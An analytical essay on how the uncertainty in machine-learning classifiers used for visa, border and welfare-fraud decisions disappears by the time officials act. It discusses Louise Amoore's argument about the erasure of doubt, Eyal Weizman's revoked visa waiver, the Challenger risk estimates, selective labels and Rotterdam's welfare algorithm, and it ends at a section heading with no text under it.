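# The erasure of doubt in machine learning decisions about travellers and citizens

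## How a person's data becomes a decision

Governments use computer programs to help decide which travellers to question, which visas to refuse and which benefit claims to investigate. Many of these programs are classifiers, which assign cases to categories, and the ones discussed here do so based on past examples. These classifiers compute with probabilities, but the official who acts on their output often sees a plain label such as "high risk" or "match". In *Doubtful Algorithms*, the political geographer Louise Amoore writes of "the erasure of the doubtfulness of algorithms at the point of decision". Erasure of doubt, for short, means that a system's uncertainty disappears somewhere between the computation and the decision, which matters most to a person who thinks the label is wrong.

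Eyal Weizman is one such person. An architect with British and Israeli passports, he founded Forensic Architecture, a research agency at Goldsmiths, University of London, that investigates human rights violations. On 12 February 2020, two days before his flight to Miami for an exhibition of the agency's work, the US embassy emailed him to revoke his visa waiver. The email gave no reason and no opportunity to appeal, according to Weizman's *The algorithm is watching you*, an edited version of the statement his wife presented at the opening in his place. When he went to the embassy in London to apply for a visa, an officer told him that "the algorithm" had identified a security threat.

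"I don't see what the system flagged up," the officer told Weizman, according to The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020). He suggested that the trigger might be something Weizman was involved in, people he knew, places he had been, hotels he had stayed at, or a pattern of relations among these, and asked Weizman to help him work it out. Weizman would have had to provide 15 years of travel history, including who had paid for the trips, and the names of any contacts who might have triggered the system. He declined because people in danger trust his agency with sensitive information, and he stayed in London.

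He left the embassy without knowing which data had counted against him, how much they had counted, or whether anyone had reviewed the case before the email was sent. All of this comes from his own account of the conversation. The State Department told the New York Times that visa records are confidential and that it could not discuss the case, as Moynihan reported in *Forensic Architecture founder says United States denied him a visa*. A spokesman for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) said only that officers may select people for extra screening based on factors such as their activities, associations and travel patterns.

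CBP, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), screens visitors with a database called the Automated Targeting System, and it is uncertain whether "algorithm" is the right word for it. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) explains that the system compares travellers' details with watch lists, law enforcement records and rules, which are patterns that CBP draws from its officers' experience, past cases, trends and raw intelligence. Cargo gets a score, and in some places the system automatically holds a shipment whose score passes a set level. According to the same document, travellers get no score. Instead, the system checks whether they match a rule, and an officer reviews any match.

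So nothing public shows that a score from a machine-learning model flagged Weizman. The document predates his case by three years, so it does not rule this out either. The Intercept reports that DHS paid DataRobot $200,000 in 2018 to test predictive models for spotting high-risk passengers at foreign airports. CBP also uses the historical data in its targeting system to model threats, and Just Security's *DHS Must Evaluate and Overhaul its Flawed Automated Systems* criticises the department for publishing almost nothing about how that modelling works.

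The DHS assessment may explain the officer's ignorance. When the State Department submits a visa application for screening, the system's response indicates whether DHS found derogatory information about the applicant. If London received such a response, the officer learned little from it except that DHS had found derogatory information.

### From training labels to the official record

When an agency uses a trained classifier, a case passes through seven stages: training labels, model, score, threshold, flag, official and record. For example, a hypothetical border agency wants to identify visitors who will overstay. It starts with the files of past visitors, each labelled "overstayed" or "left on time". Engineers call this labelled data the ground truth, whether or not the labels are correct. If a clerk forgot to log a departure, a visitor who left on time is labelled "overstayed".

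Training then adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs come close to the labels. A neural network can have hundreds of millions of these weights. Once trained, the model can process data about people who have no label.

When a new traveller applies, a model turns the details of her form, booking and earlier trips into one number, 0.62. Policy determines how much data the model receives, and that policy changes. The United States requires visitors from 42 visa-waiver countries to apply through an online system, ESTA, whose form asks about social media accounts. On 10 December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection published a notice of changes that would require applicants to list five years of social media. Scott criticises the changes as a new surveillance initiative in *Coming to America* (2026). Van der Velde reported in *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*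 (2026) that the question was still optional a year after the notice.

The traveller's score is 0.62. If the agency's scores are calibrated, about 62 of every 100 visitors who score 0.62 overstay and the rest leave on time. The agency treats any case that scores above a threshold as belonging to the category. It set the threshold at 0.60 after weighing missed overstayers against the number of people its officers can question.

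The program compares the visitor's score of 0.62 with the threshold of 0.60 and flags her because her score is higher. The comparison has only two possible results, so the flag doesn't show how far her score is above the threshold. A visitor who scores 0.99 gets the same flag, and the officer's screen can show the same thing for both of them, a name, a photograph and the words "high risk". Yet about one in 100 visitors who score 0.99 would leave on time, compared with 38 in 100 who score 0.62. A third visitor, who scores 0.58, is not flagged, though his score is much closer to hers than hers is to 0.99.

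An agency could show its officers the number. In tests of iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded system meant to detect deception from biometric cues, the border agent received a risk number that the traveller could not see. Migration Information Source's *As Governments Build Advanced Surveillance Systems to Push Borders Out* says that nobody outside knew how much this number affected the decision. Wording can also preserve some doubt. According to DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), an entry in the department's inventory of its AI systems, CBP has a tool that searches social media and gives officers "possible matches" to review by hand. The department says the output is never the sole basis for a decision.

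In the invented case, the officer questions the traveller, refuses her entry and writes "high risk, refused" in her file. The 0.62 may survive in a server log, but the next official who opens the file reads those words. The record can also inform later vetting. In the American system, as Just Security describes it, officers may add what they find in an inspection to the database used for that purpose.

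### Two reasons for a score of 0.62

The traveller's score could rest on a lot of relevant data or on very little. Suppose the agency has files on 50,000 earlier visitors whose answers on the form resemble hers, and 62% of them overstayed. Another 50,000 files would barely change her score. The remaining uncertainty about whether she will overstay is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance and more data would not remove it. Suppose instead that only eight earlier visitors took her route, and that her score reflects mostly people who are not much like her. Fifty more files from that route might move it to 0.30 or to 0.90. Her score then carries a good deal of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned.

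One common way to tell the two apart is to train several versions of the model and see whether they agree. With 50,000 similar files, every version gives her about 0.62. With eight, perhaps half the versions give 0.30 and half give 0.94, which also averages 0.62. Researchers often measure the uncertainty in a score *p* by its entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

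The entropy of the average score is the total uncertainty. The average of the versions' separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the remainder is the epistemic part. For the traveller, the total is 0.958 bits whether the versions agree or split between 0.30 and 0.94. If they agree, all of it is aleatoric. If they split, 0.604 bits are aleatoric and 0.354 are epistemic. The threshold uses only the average score, so the flag is the same in both cases, although in the second it might be sensible to find out more before acting.

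These figures look more exact than they are. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that researchers have used each of the two terms for several distinct quantities. It also shows that the epistemic part of this formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor. It is safer to use the distinction to identify where doubt comes from than to measure how much there is.

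Aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the agency chose to ask, so it is not a fixed property of the traveller. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, explains that measuring additional features can reduce it. If the form had a field for them, a letter from the traveller's employer or the date of her sister's wedding back home might settle a question that 50,000 files cannot.

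Once a threshold is in place, either sort of uncertainty can lead to a false positive or a false negative. If the traveller at 0.62 would have left on time, her flag is a false positive, a flag on someone who does not belong to the category. If the visitor at 0.58 overstays, he is a false negative, a member of the category whom the classifier missed. Exit records will probably reveal his overstay eventually, but her false positive may never be discovered, because if an officer turns her back at the airport, she never gets the chance to leave on time.

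### Three kinds of dispute

A contested classification is a label that the person concerned, or someone acting for her, disputes as mistaken, unprovable or wrongly defined. A more accurate system, the usual remedy for error, addresses only the first complaint, but people tend to treat all three as error.

Mistaken identity is the clearest case. A watch list contains another woman with the traveller's name and date of birth, and the program wrongly matches the traveller to that entry. Her identity is already a fact, which a passport or a set of fingerprints can establish. Better matching and cleaner files reduce the number of such mistakes, and when one still happens, she can at least point to this evidence.

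A forecast is much harder for a traveller to dispute, because when the decision is made there is no fact yet about what she will do after she lands. US visa-waiver law, in the text FindLaw publishes, has the Secretary of Homeland Security make such a forecast by determining whether "a law enforcement or security risk" exists in letting a person travel. A better model would flag fewer people who would have gone home, which would benefit them. It would not settle her dispute, because accuracy is measured over many past cases and her outcome is not among them. She can show a return ticket and a work contract as evidence that she will leave, the officer can reply that 62 in 100 visitors like her stayed on, and both may be right.

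The people whose records are used to judge a traveller can have very little in common with her. Migration Information Source recounts a case, identified by the French academic Didier Bigo, in which women from a village in Côte d'Ivoire could not enter the European Union because some emigrants from the same village had faced prostitution charges ten years before. The charges may all have been recorded correctly, but the women had to rebut a prediction about themselves based on other people's conduct.

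People can disagree about the category itself. A benefits office might label every unreported change of income as fraud, including that of a claimant who misread the form. She could admit that she didn't report the income but deny that an honest mistake is fraud. The classifier's accuracy can't settle this dispute, because it measures only how often the output matches the labels. If the labels follow the office's definition, a classifier with 100% accuracy will flag every such mistake as fraud. CBP's targeting rules depend on a looser term than "fraud", which is "suspicious". According to Just Security, officials use "patterns of suspicious activity", along with law enforcement data and classified intelligence, to write the rules that single travellers out.

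Weizman's own objection was mostly of this type. He told The Intercept that, to investigate a 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, his team read about the effects of chlorine, followed YouTube channels run by people close to the resistance, and sometimes exchanged direct messages with people in Syria. A system that defines a threat by a pattern of contacts could record all these contacts correctly and still be unable to tell an investigator from a threat. Margaret Huang, then executive director of Amnesty International USA, went further and called the refusal "ideological exclusion via algorithm".

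But Weizman's case may have been different. Eliot Higgins of the investigative group Bellingcat speculated to The Intercept that online supporters of the Syrian government had sent false reports about Weizman to the American authorities, which would make it a dispute about facts. Or an official may have made a prediction from accurate information. Each possibility calls for a different reply: evidence against the false report, assurances about the purpose of the trip, or an argument about what human rights investigators do. Weizman could not tell which reply was needed, and the officer's only offer was that he guess which of his contacts had caused the trouble and hand over their names.

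## Amoore's argument about the erasure of doubt

Weizman's embassy officer had a conclusion but did not know how it had been reached. Louise Amoore of Durham University has a general explanation of how a doubtful computation becomes such a conclusion. She first gave it as a lecture in 2015, and the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* published it as *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019). She starts with a 1955 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who had worked on the atomic bomb. Feynman told the US National Academy of Sciences that scientists must leave room for doubt, and that it is possible to live without knowing. Amoore thinks machine learning attracts governments because it offers the opposite, a way to act on an uncertain future as though it were already settled.

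### How many possibilities become one output

Amoore's argument begins with the ground truth, the labelled data that an output must agree with for engineers to call it correct. She concludes that anyone who calls an output false is disputing an odd kind of truth. A prisoner may show that a program wrongly gave him a high probability of reoffending, even though the program may have computed exactly what its data imply. She also describes a sales pitch to government departments by the company Recorded Future, whose software sends alerts about protests, attacks and unrest. The company trained part of the software on "trusted threat list sources", which served as the ground truth about what is malicious. The model learns any mistake in such a list as fact.

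A neural network has hidden layers, with adjustable weights, between its input and its output. Amoore sees in them a great many possible paths from a traveller's details to a score, any of which different weights might have favoured. Her evidence comes from interviews with people who design neural networks for border and immigration control. One computer scientist told her that he "plays with" his networks. He had trained a model on past travel and immigration records, and he took it to the uniformed border operations team in the next building to test it against specified target outputs. The designers would adjust weights in one of the hidden layers and watch whether the risk scores moved towards or away from the target.

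A small change in the weights changes the score and may change the decision. In the invented border agency, the traveller who scored 0.62 might have scored 0.58 after another afternoon of adjustments, and no officer would have questioned her. Amoore's interviews show that a score depends on choices that people made by trial and error. They can't show how often such adjustments change what happens to anyone, because Amoore doesn't name the agency, say what the target was or report how far the scores moved.

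According to Amoore, the structure of a neural network requires its final output to be a single value between 0 and 1. Whatever alternatives the layers contained, the official gets one number, or a flag derived from it, and acts on it as if it were beyond doubt. The algorithm, in her words, is "full of doubt and yet it decides with indifference". The weights are as provisional after the output as before it, and the output is itself a probability, but this doubt no longer affects what happens next.

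### The Challenger numbers

Amoore's main example, the Challenger disaster, predates modern machine learning. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, and on earlier flights hot gas had leaked past some of them and eroded the rubber. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the seals, warned NASA not to launch below that temperature. The next day it was 28°F (−2°C). NASA had left the temperature data out of its decision, reasoning that erosion had also occurred on warmer days. The 24 past flights without a mission failure also seemed to show that flying was safe.

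NASA told the commission that the probability of a failed mission was 1 in 100,000. Feynman replied that this would mean NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years between accidents. According to Amoore, he then asked the people who worked on the components to write their own estimates on slips of paper. The seal engineers put the probability of failure at 1 in 25, the figure for the orbiter's engines was 1 in 200, and no slip came close to NASA's figure. Feynman complained that NASA tended to "aggregate out" the small failings that its engineers knew about.

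Arithmetic supports his point about the 24 flights. If the true failure rate was 1 in 25, the chance of 24 successes in a row was (24/25)²⁴, or about 38%. At 1 in 200 it was about 89%, and at 1 in 100,000 it was almost 100%. The 24 successes would not have been surprising at any of these rates, so they gave NASA little reason to believe the lowest.

It is less clear whether the example supports Amoore's wider thesis. She says Feynman wanted to dramatise a risk nobody could calculate, not to correct an inaccurate figure. But a shuttle can't be safer than a seal it depends on. If seals fail disastrously once in 25 flights, the risk to the mission is at least 1 in 25, which is 4,000 times NASA's figure. Anyone with the engineers' slips could have found this ordinary error.

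The example works better as a story about an organisation. Engineers who had handled the eroded rings had doubts, but the launch went ahead. When Feynman asked why NASA's calculations had not included those doubts, someone told him it was better if "they" didn't hear the truth, because then they could not be in a position to lie to Congress.

### Why transparency, correction and review do not satisfy her

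Critics of a harmful classifier often want to open the black box by having its inner workings published or explained. Amoore discusses this demand in *Cloud Ethics* (2020), which develops her 2019 argument. One of her cases is a 2017 New York City bill that called on the city to publish the source code behind its automated decisions. Erin McElroy, in a review of the book for Society and Space, explains that Amoore thinks this insufficient because the writing of an algorithm extends well beyond its code, into the data of all the people it learns from. The invented border agency's code, for example, might contain full instructions for adjusting weights but no information about the visitors whose files determined them.

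Amoore also draws on Judith Butler, who argues that people cannot give complete accounts of themselves either. Demanding full clarity from an algorithm therefore sets a standard that no human decision-maker meets. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects total transparency, but it is a weak answer to a traveller who would be content to learn which three of her answers raised her score.

Amoore argues against correcting errors because designers can use a wrongful detention or a false positive to adjust the weights of the next model, so a critic who lists errors helps to build it. *For cloud ethics* applies her book to a tool that Amazon developed in 2014 to score job applicants. The company trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked applicants down for details such as attending a women's college. Amazon abandoned the tool and looked for ways to build diversity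 into its recruiting software. But even a version without that bias would have judged applicants by patterns in other people's careers.

The third remedy is the human in the loop, whom Amoore calls "an impossible figure". When police use face recognition in the street, an operator decides whether to stop the person the system has picked out, but cannot perceive the weights, thresholds and biases behind the selection. Her objection is about what a reviewer could know, so it doesn't depend on experiments about how often reviewers defer to machines. It goes too far, because although nobody can review millions of weights, a reviewer can discover that the traveller has been misidentified or has a job to go back to without understanding any of them.

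### Doubt as a practice

Amoore proposes to "reinstate" doubt by restoring to a decision the doubts people had about its parts. Feynman's slips of paper are the model. In the invented agency, someone would ask the clerks how often a departure goes unlogged, ask the engineers how much the scores moved in their last week of adjustments, and keep the answers with the traveller's flag. Amoore's own examples are statements of limits, such as that a biometric matcher cannot read a face in 14% of cases because of the lighting, or that the training data have established what will look normal.

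Amoore isn't sure that the method carries over from rockets to software. She leaves open whether one could ask computer scientists to write down the probability that their piece of a machine-learning system will fail. Algorithms act on the outputs of other algorithms, and errors go back into the model, so she wonders how an estimate on a slip of paper could account for that.

The doubt Amoore has in mind is "posthuman", a term she takes from writers such as Donna Haraway and N. Katherine Hayles, for whom thinking and acting belong to combinations of people and devices as well as to individual humans. Posthuman doubt arises within such a combination rather than from an outside judgement of it. For example, a network may fail to recognise a face because its training data lacked the relevant measurements, or an analyst looking at a screen of risk scores may suspect that the model is overfitting,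 meaning that it has learned quirks of its training data that will not recur.

Amoore's idea of doubt also differs from that of Descartes, who distrusted his senses in order to arrive at something certain. She doesn't expect doubt to end in certainty, and she wants decision makers to doubt themselves as well as their data. Till Straube, writing in a forum on her book *Cloud Ethics* introduced by Dwyer and O'Grady, finds part of this vague and asks what body she means when she describes doubt as "embodied" in an algorithm's learning.

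### From a misrecognised face to generative AI

*Cloud Ethics* gives the reduction a new name, "double political foreclosure". Amoore (2022) restates the idea in *Machine learning political orders*. A model first condenses many possibilities into one output that appears to resolve a political difficulty, and that output then closes off claims that people might have made later. The second step adds to the erasure of doubt because the refused visitor loses both the chance to dispute her score and the trip on which she could have proved it wrong.

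Amoore thinks that some effects of a mistaken identification remain after it is corrected, as the case of Amara Majeed, a Muslim American woman whose parents came from Sri Lanka, illustrates. On 25 April 2019, Majeed woke to find her photograph circulating on social media. The Sri Lankan authorities had published it among pictures of people wanted for the Easter Sunday bombings four days earlier. In *The deep border*, Amoore (2021) explains that a facial recognition algorithm had given a similarity score above the threshold that the state accepted for an identification. The police had mistaken Majeed for another woman, and they issued a correction later that day. Majeed received racist abuse and death threats.

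A similarity score measures how closely two images resemble each other. By the time the public saw the result, it was presented as a wanted person's face. This is the erasure of doubt in its simplest form, but Amoore thinks the error distracts from what software could infer from Majeed's writing. Three years earlier, Majeed had written an open letter to Donald Trump in which she called herself an activist and a feminist and said her mission was to use her life to undo hatred. Software that analyses text could extract "Muslim", "my mission" and "use my life" and combine them into a sign of danger. Amoore calls a border that relies on such inferred attributes the deep border. The biometric border checks a body against a record, so correcting a face match does not affect the deep border.

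In describing the case, Amoore gives neither the score nor the threshold, and she cites no evidence that any agency analysed Majeed's letter. The mistaken identification is therefore documented, but the analysis of the letter is only a possibility. Majeed could prove that she was not the woman the police wanted, but if an agency did analyse her letter, she could not prove that her words were harmless, because their meaning would come from a pattern in other people's data.

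*Machine learning political orders* explains how deep learning changes the way people can dispute a decision. Amoore's example of an older kind of algorithm is a credit rule: if income is below X and savings are below Y, the applicant is high-risk, and otherwise low-risk. An applicant who knows the rule can show that her savings exceed Y, or argue that Y is too high. In deep learning, nobody writes such a condition. The network derives its own features from the examples, and engineers don't know in advance what those features will be. Amoore is concerned about states that begin to treat political conflicts as problems of finding the right model. The person labelled high-risk has a more immediate difficulty, because no one can tell her what condition she is supposed to have met.

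Amoore has since turned to generative AI. *A world model* (Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, 2024) describes a "zero shot politics", after the engineers' term for a model that performs a task without having seen examples of it. The phrase refers to governing with models intended for data and tasks they have not encountered. If the 2019 argument is right, using such models makes the problem worse, because a new task may have no labelled past cases to check for errors against. Amoore and her co-authors followed this paper with *Politics of the Prompt* (2025), an article on prompting.

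In late 2025 Amoore also commented on HMRC, the UK tax agency, which had cut child benefit for 35,000 families because of incomplete travel data. It had flagged people as emigrants, often when they had returned by a different route. She put "errors" in quotation marks because she thought the case illustrated the logic of machine learning, in which travel data has long stood in for something else. Early terrorism algorithms, for instance, used one-way flights. The comparison is apt, but a simple program that looks for a departure without a return would make the reported mistake without any machine learning.

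### In the mathematics or in the use?

One objection to Amoore's argument is that a score already expresses doubt. An official who saw the traveller's 0.62 would know that the matter was far from certain, but the words "high risk" hide this. Amoore's claim that a network's structure dictates a single value is also too strong. A classifier with several categories can give a number for each, and engineers can build one that returns several labels or none. *probly* (2026), which describes software for handling uncertainty in machine learning, separates the measurement of uncertainty from a later step called a "decider". The decider may turn the same uncertain prediction into one label, a set of labels, or an abstention, so an agency that gets only a label gets it because someone chose a decider that works that way.

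Weizman's case supports the same point. If the American system still matched travellers against rules and lists without scoring them, as it did in 2017, it did not reduce his case to a number between 0 and 1, yet the officer in London still received a conclusion without an explanation. This happens whenever one office passes a conclusion to another without the reasons. *And Then the Hammer Broke* (2024) similarly distinguishes machines from the people who use them. It argues that work on machine vision may undermine what Haraway called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere, even while people use the machines to play "very destructive gods".

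Yet a score loses some doubt before any official sees it. The traveller's 0.62 could come from models that agree or from models split between 0.30 and 0.94. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) observes that when a prediction has to be made regardless of the data's limits, inherent noise and lack of knowledge are often treated the same way. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a paper about robots, warns that one confidence score can obscure such differences, and recommends keeping enough information about the sources of uncertainty to work out what evidence would resolve it. A range would keep more of that information than a single score. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator who would have said 40% might say "between 25% and 50%" instead. An officer who read "between 0.30 and 0.94" would have a reason to ask the traveller more questions.

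No format can preserve doubt about what the agency never recorded. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) states the point formally. Let *D* be the recorded facts at a given time and *B* a larger collection that also includes the unrecorded ones. The machine computes its probability from *D* alone, so a departure that a clerk forgot to log, which is in *B* but not in *D*, has no influence on the result. Every version of a model could agree on a probability of 0.99 for a visitor, and all of them could be wrong because of the missing record.

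Amoore therefore has the stronger argument about the ground truth. But the same point counts against her image of doubts that lie inside the computation until someone releases them. If anyone has this doubt, it is a clerk who knows how the exit records work, and someone has to ask the clerk because the doubt was never in the computation.

The claim that a score expresses doubt also faces a philosophical objection. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, proposes that some states of uncertainty are attitudes towards a question. An officer who wonders whether a traveller will leave on time has an open question and may look for an answer, but a program that has produced a score of 0.62 has finished its task. Amoore makes a similar point when she writes that an algorithm can hold many weighted possibilities together but "cannot live with doubt as such".

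That seems the best defence of her position. An official could see the number on the screen, with a range beside it, and still consider the case closed because 0.62 is more than 0.60. Showing the uncertainty would not by itself make anyone inquire further. But the defence has a drawback, because it attributes the erasure to the agency's habits, whereas she attributed much of it to the neural network.

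### What a wronged person can appeal to

If designers feed errors into the next model, a complaint may seem only to improve the system that caused the harm. Amoore writes that every output is used to tune a future model, even one that led to a wrongful detention. This can't be right as it stands, because designers can correct only errors that someone has found, and a mistaken refusal at the border may never come to light. The visitor's appeal may be the only way anyone learns that the flag was wrong.

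A better model also doesn't remedy the harm the old one did to someone. Majeed needed the police to withdraw her photograph, and they were right to do so, whatever anyone later did with the algorithm. Amoore is persuasive that a list of errors makes a poor case against algorithmic borders in general, but that doesn't make an error a poor ground for one person's complaint.

People can demand grounds for a decision even when they aren't disputing a fact. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) argues that a machine's high-stakes categorical claims are legitimate only when someone shows what entitles it to make them. Estimates of uncertainty can form part of that entitlement but do not replace it. The traveller can't prove that she will go home, but under this standard she wouldn't have to. She could reply that the agency has not shown why 0.62 entitles it to write "high risk" in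 her file. The paper adds that an appeal may correct one decision, but a public verdict reaches many people who will never contest it, as when Majeed's photograph went around the world before the correction.

In her response to the review forum, Amoore points to people who refuse the inference altogether. She cites her newspaper article on the algorithm that determined British students' exam results in 2020. The authorities eventually dropped those results, at least for some students. Students who object in this way don't need to show that a grade was inaccurate, because their complaint is about having their future inferred like that. But the students got their results at about the same time and could compare them, whereas a traveller who has lost her visa waiver probably doesn't know anyone else with the same flag.

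Several reviewers doubt that her ethics gives such people enough. In the same forum, Emily Gilbert of the University of Toronto worries that attention to the opacity of algorithms "seems to shy away from holding to account" their effects, and finds it unclear how to address racial bias. She adds that armies still invest in algorithms they recognise as partial or complex, and that the unruliness of algorithms makes armies anxious and eager to control them. Pip Thornton wants the discussion to deal more firmly with the technology companies that profit. McElroy points to tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who drew on their experience, without needing cloud ethics, to organise and stop their landlord from installing a facial recognition system. By contrast, Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, considers it one of the book's greatest merits that it never turns to policy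 or concrete action.

Amoore replies that the question of who is responsible is fundamental, but that nobody can give the clear account that accountability usually requires. People can give partial accounts, and asking for them opens a decision to question at more points. She considers the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam important but insufficient. Naming one culprit may also help a practice spread. She agrees that Google employees had to protest against Project Maven, a military programme for which the company supplied object recognition, but the protest did little about Dex-Net, a three-dimensional object recognition system funded by Google and the US Department of Defense.

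This explains why blaming a single company may not be enough, but it leaves Gilbert without an answer about who is accountable to the woman at the airport. Amoore's own example suggests a better reply. NASA's managers didn't need a complete theory of cold rubber to be responsible for the launch, because they went ahead after the engineers had warned them. Similarly, an agency that knows its exit records have gaps can be held responsible for treating a narrow score as a fact, even if no one can explain the model. A partial account then becomes evidence of what the agency knew when it acted. This requires someone to write the doubts down, which is a matter for law and procedure as much as for ethics.

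### Certainty since the alphabet

Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, also hold that AI manufactures certainty. They call it a "technology of certainty" and trace it to the Greek alphabet, which divided speech into small standard units that people could rearrange. Language models also divide text into units, and predict which comes next. Given the beginning of a sentence about why a government introduced emergency border controls, a model may continue with "security" or "migration" because such words often follow, without reference to any actual event. The erasure Amoore describes is, if anything, more complete in language models, because a classifier's flag is at least based on a score, while a reader of a fluent sentence usually gets no number.

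Amoore thinks the doubt survives inside the algorithm. Braun and Zanotti instead think the pursuit of certainty creates new uncertainty around the algorithm, because even developers cannot fully retrace how their models work and people fear losing control of them. Braun and Zanotti call this *pharmakon*, a Greek word for a drug that may cure or poison.

They also apply the argument to regulators. They distinguish operational uncertainty, which better information can turn into a calculable risk, from radical uncertainty, which can't be predicted or quantified. They argue that the European Union's rules confuse the two by sorting AI systems into "unacceptable", "high", "limited" and "minimal" risk and requiring human oversight of the high-risk ones. The rules label an AI system "high risk" in roughly the same way that Amoore's border algorithm labels a traveller.

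The alphabet is too broad an explanation. Paper visa files use it too, and it doesn't explain why one agency would show its officers a range and another a label. Amoore's account is narrower and identifies things an investigator can examine: the labels, the weights, the output and the desk where someone acts on it. Braun and Zanotti's alternative to regulation, an ethics of practice attentive to "resonance" that includes citizens, gives the investigator little help with this. Their idea of radical uncertainty is more useful. Suppose that a war breaks out in the traveller's country a week before she applies. The agency's 50,000 files all come from peacetime, and nobody knows whether they still help predict who will go home, but the classifier gives her 0.62 anyway.

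## Uncertain labels and models that disagree

The traveller's score of 0.62 depends on choices people made before she applied. Clerks labelled the files of earlier visitors, and engineers chose one trained model from many that would have performed about as well. The labels may be wrong, and another model might have cleared her, but the score alone doesn't show either possibility.

### Where labels come from

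The border agency would like to train its classifier on who overstayed, but it has only the officers' decisions for visitors they turned away. If it treated each refusal as proof that the person was a risk, the model would learn to predict officers' decisions instead of overstays.

Leaving these people's files out creates a different problem, known as selective labels. The agency knows outcomes only for a non-random part of the population, because earlier decisions determined who could have one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail, the example Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but it cannot find out if the judge detains the defendant.

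Suppose 1,000 people ask to enter the country, officers refuse 200, and 80 of the 800 they admit overstay. The overstay rate among those admitted is 10%. Among all 1,000 it could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the refused visitors would have overstayed, to 28%, if all of them would have. The agency can replace this range with one figure by assuming that refused visitors would have behaved like admitted visitors with the same recorded details. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision maker may have seen things that nobody recorded. If officers refused people for evasive answers that were never recorded, the assumption fails and the agency has only the range.

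When outcomes are missing, a model can also learn patterns that don't hold for most people. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this happens in models that detect heart disease from electrocardiograms. Suppose doctors send patients with unremarkable traces for a definitive test mainly when something else about them is worrying. Many of those patients turn out to be ill, so a model trained only on tested patients may associate an unremarkable trace with heart disease, though no such association exists among untested patients. Similarly, if a benefits office investigates people with tidy files only after a tip from a neighbour, its model could learn to treat tidy files as suspicious.

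An agency may ask several people to label each file and keep the majority's answer. Suppose files are split evenly between two categories, and three clerks, who err independently, each label a file correctly 80% of the time. The majority is right about 90% of the time, which is better than one clerk alone. But a unanimous label is right more than 98% of the time, and a two-to-one label only 80%. Unless someone stores the votes, both kinds of label look equally certain in the training data. And if the clerks disagree because they have different ideas of what counts as fraud, adding more clerks will only show which idea is more popular.

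### Rotterdam's fraud label

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a classifier built with help from the consulting firm Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how the investigative newsroom and the magazine WIRED analysed the system. The city gave them the model and its source code but refused to release the training data. It sent a file of charts instead, and the reporters found real rows of data in the file's code, without names or fraud labels.

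The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions. Each tree was trained to correct the errors of the trees before it, and their combined output was a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked recipients by score, referred the top tenth, and investigated about 1,000 people a year.

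Everyone in the training data had already been investigated. Officials had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips or "theme" investigations, which could cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city also added the results for people the model itself had selected. About half the people in the training data were labelled "yes fraud", according to Lighthouse Reports, whereas investigations of a random sample found violations by about 21%. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk that an ordinary recipient poses. That alone might not have mattered much, because the city used the scores only to rank people.

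People under 27 made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the actual set contained 52. Yet age influenced the score more than any other variable. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Nobody outside the city knows how officials selected the 52, but if most had come to the city's attention through tips, the model would have learned about young people on welfare mainly from those already under suspicion.

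The label "yes fraud" covered both deliberate and accidental violations. Dutch law requires recipients to report changes in their finances or living situation, and Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to discover such changes quickly, before people had to repay large sums. That aim is reasonable, but a label like "unreported change" would fit it better. In the training data, a recipient who forgot a form and one who hid a job both counted as examples of fraud. The 21% from the random sample is therefore probably not a fraud rate either.

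Rotterdam's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If that means it found 1.5 times as many violations as random selection, about 32 of every 100 people it selected had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for the reporters, called the model "essentially random guessing". The two judgements do not quite agree, since a 50% improvement is better than random guessing. But if the city tested the model on the same sort of people it had trained on, neither judgement shows how well it worked on ordinary recipients.

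The reporters showed that the model flagged people who had not passed the Dutch language requirement almost twice as often as people who had. Without the labels, they couldn't find out how many of the extra flags were wrong, or whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. Rotterdam suspended the system in 2021 after its own tests found bias that the city could not remove.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

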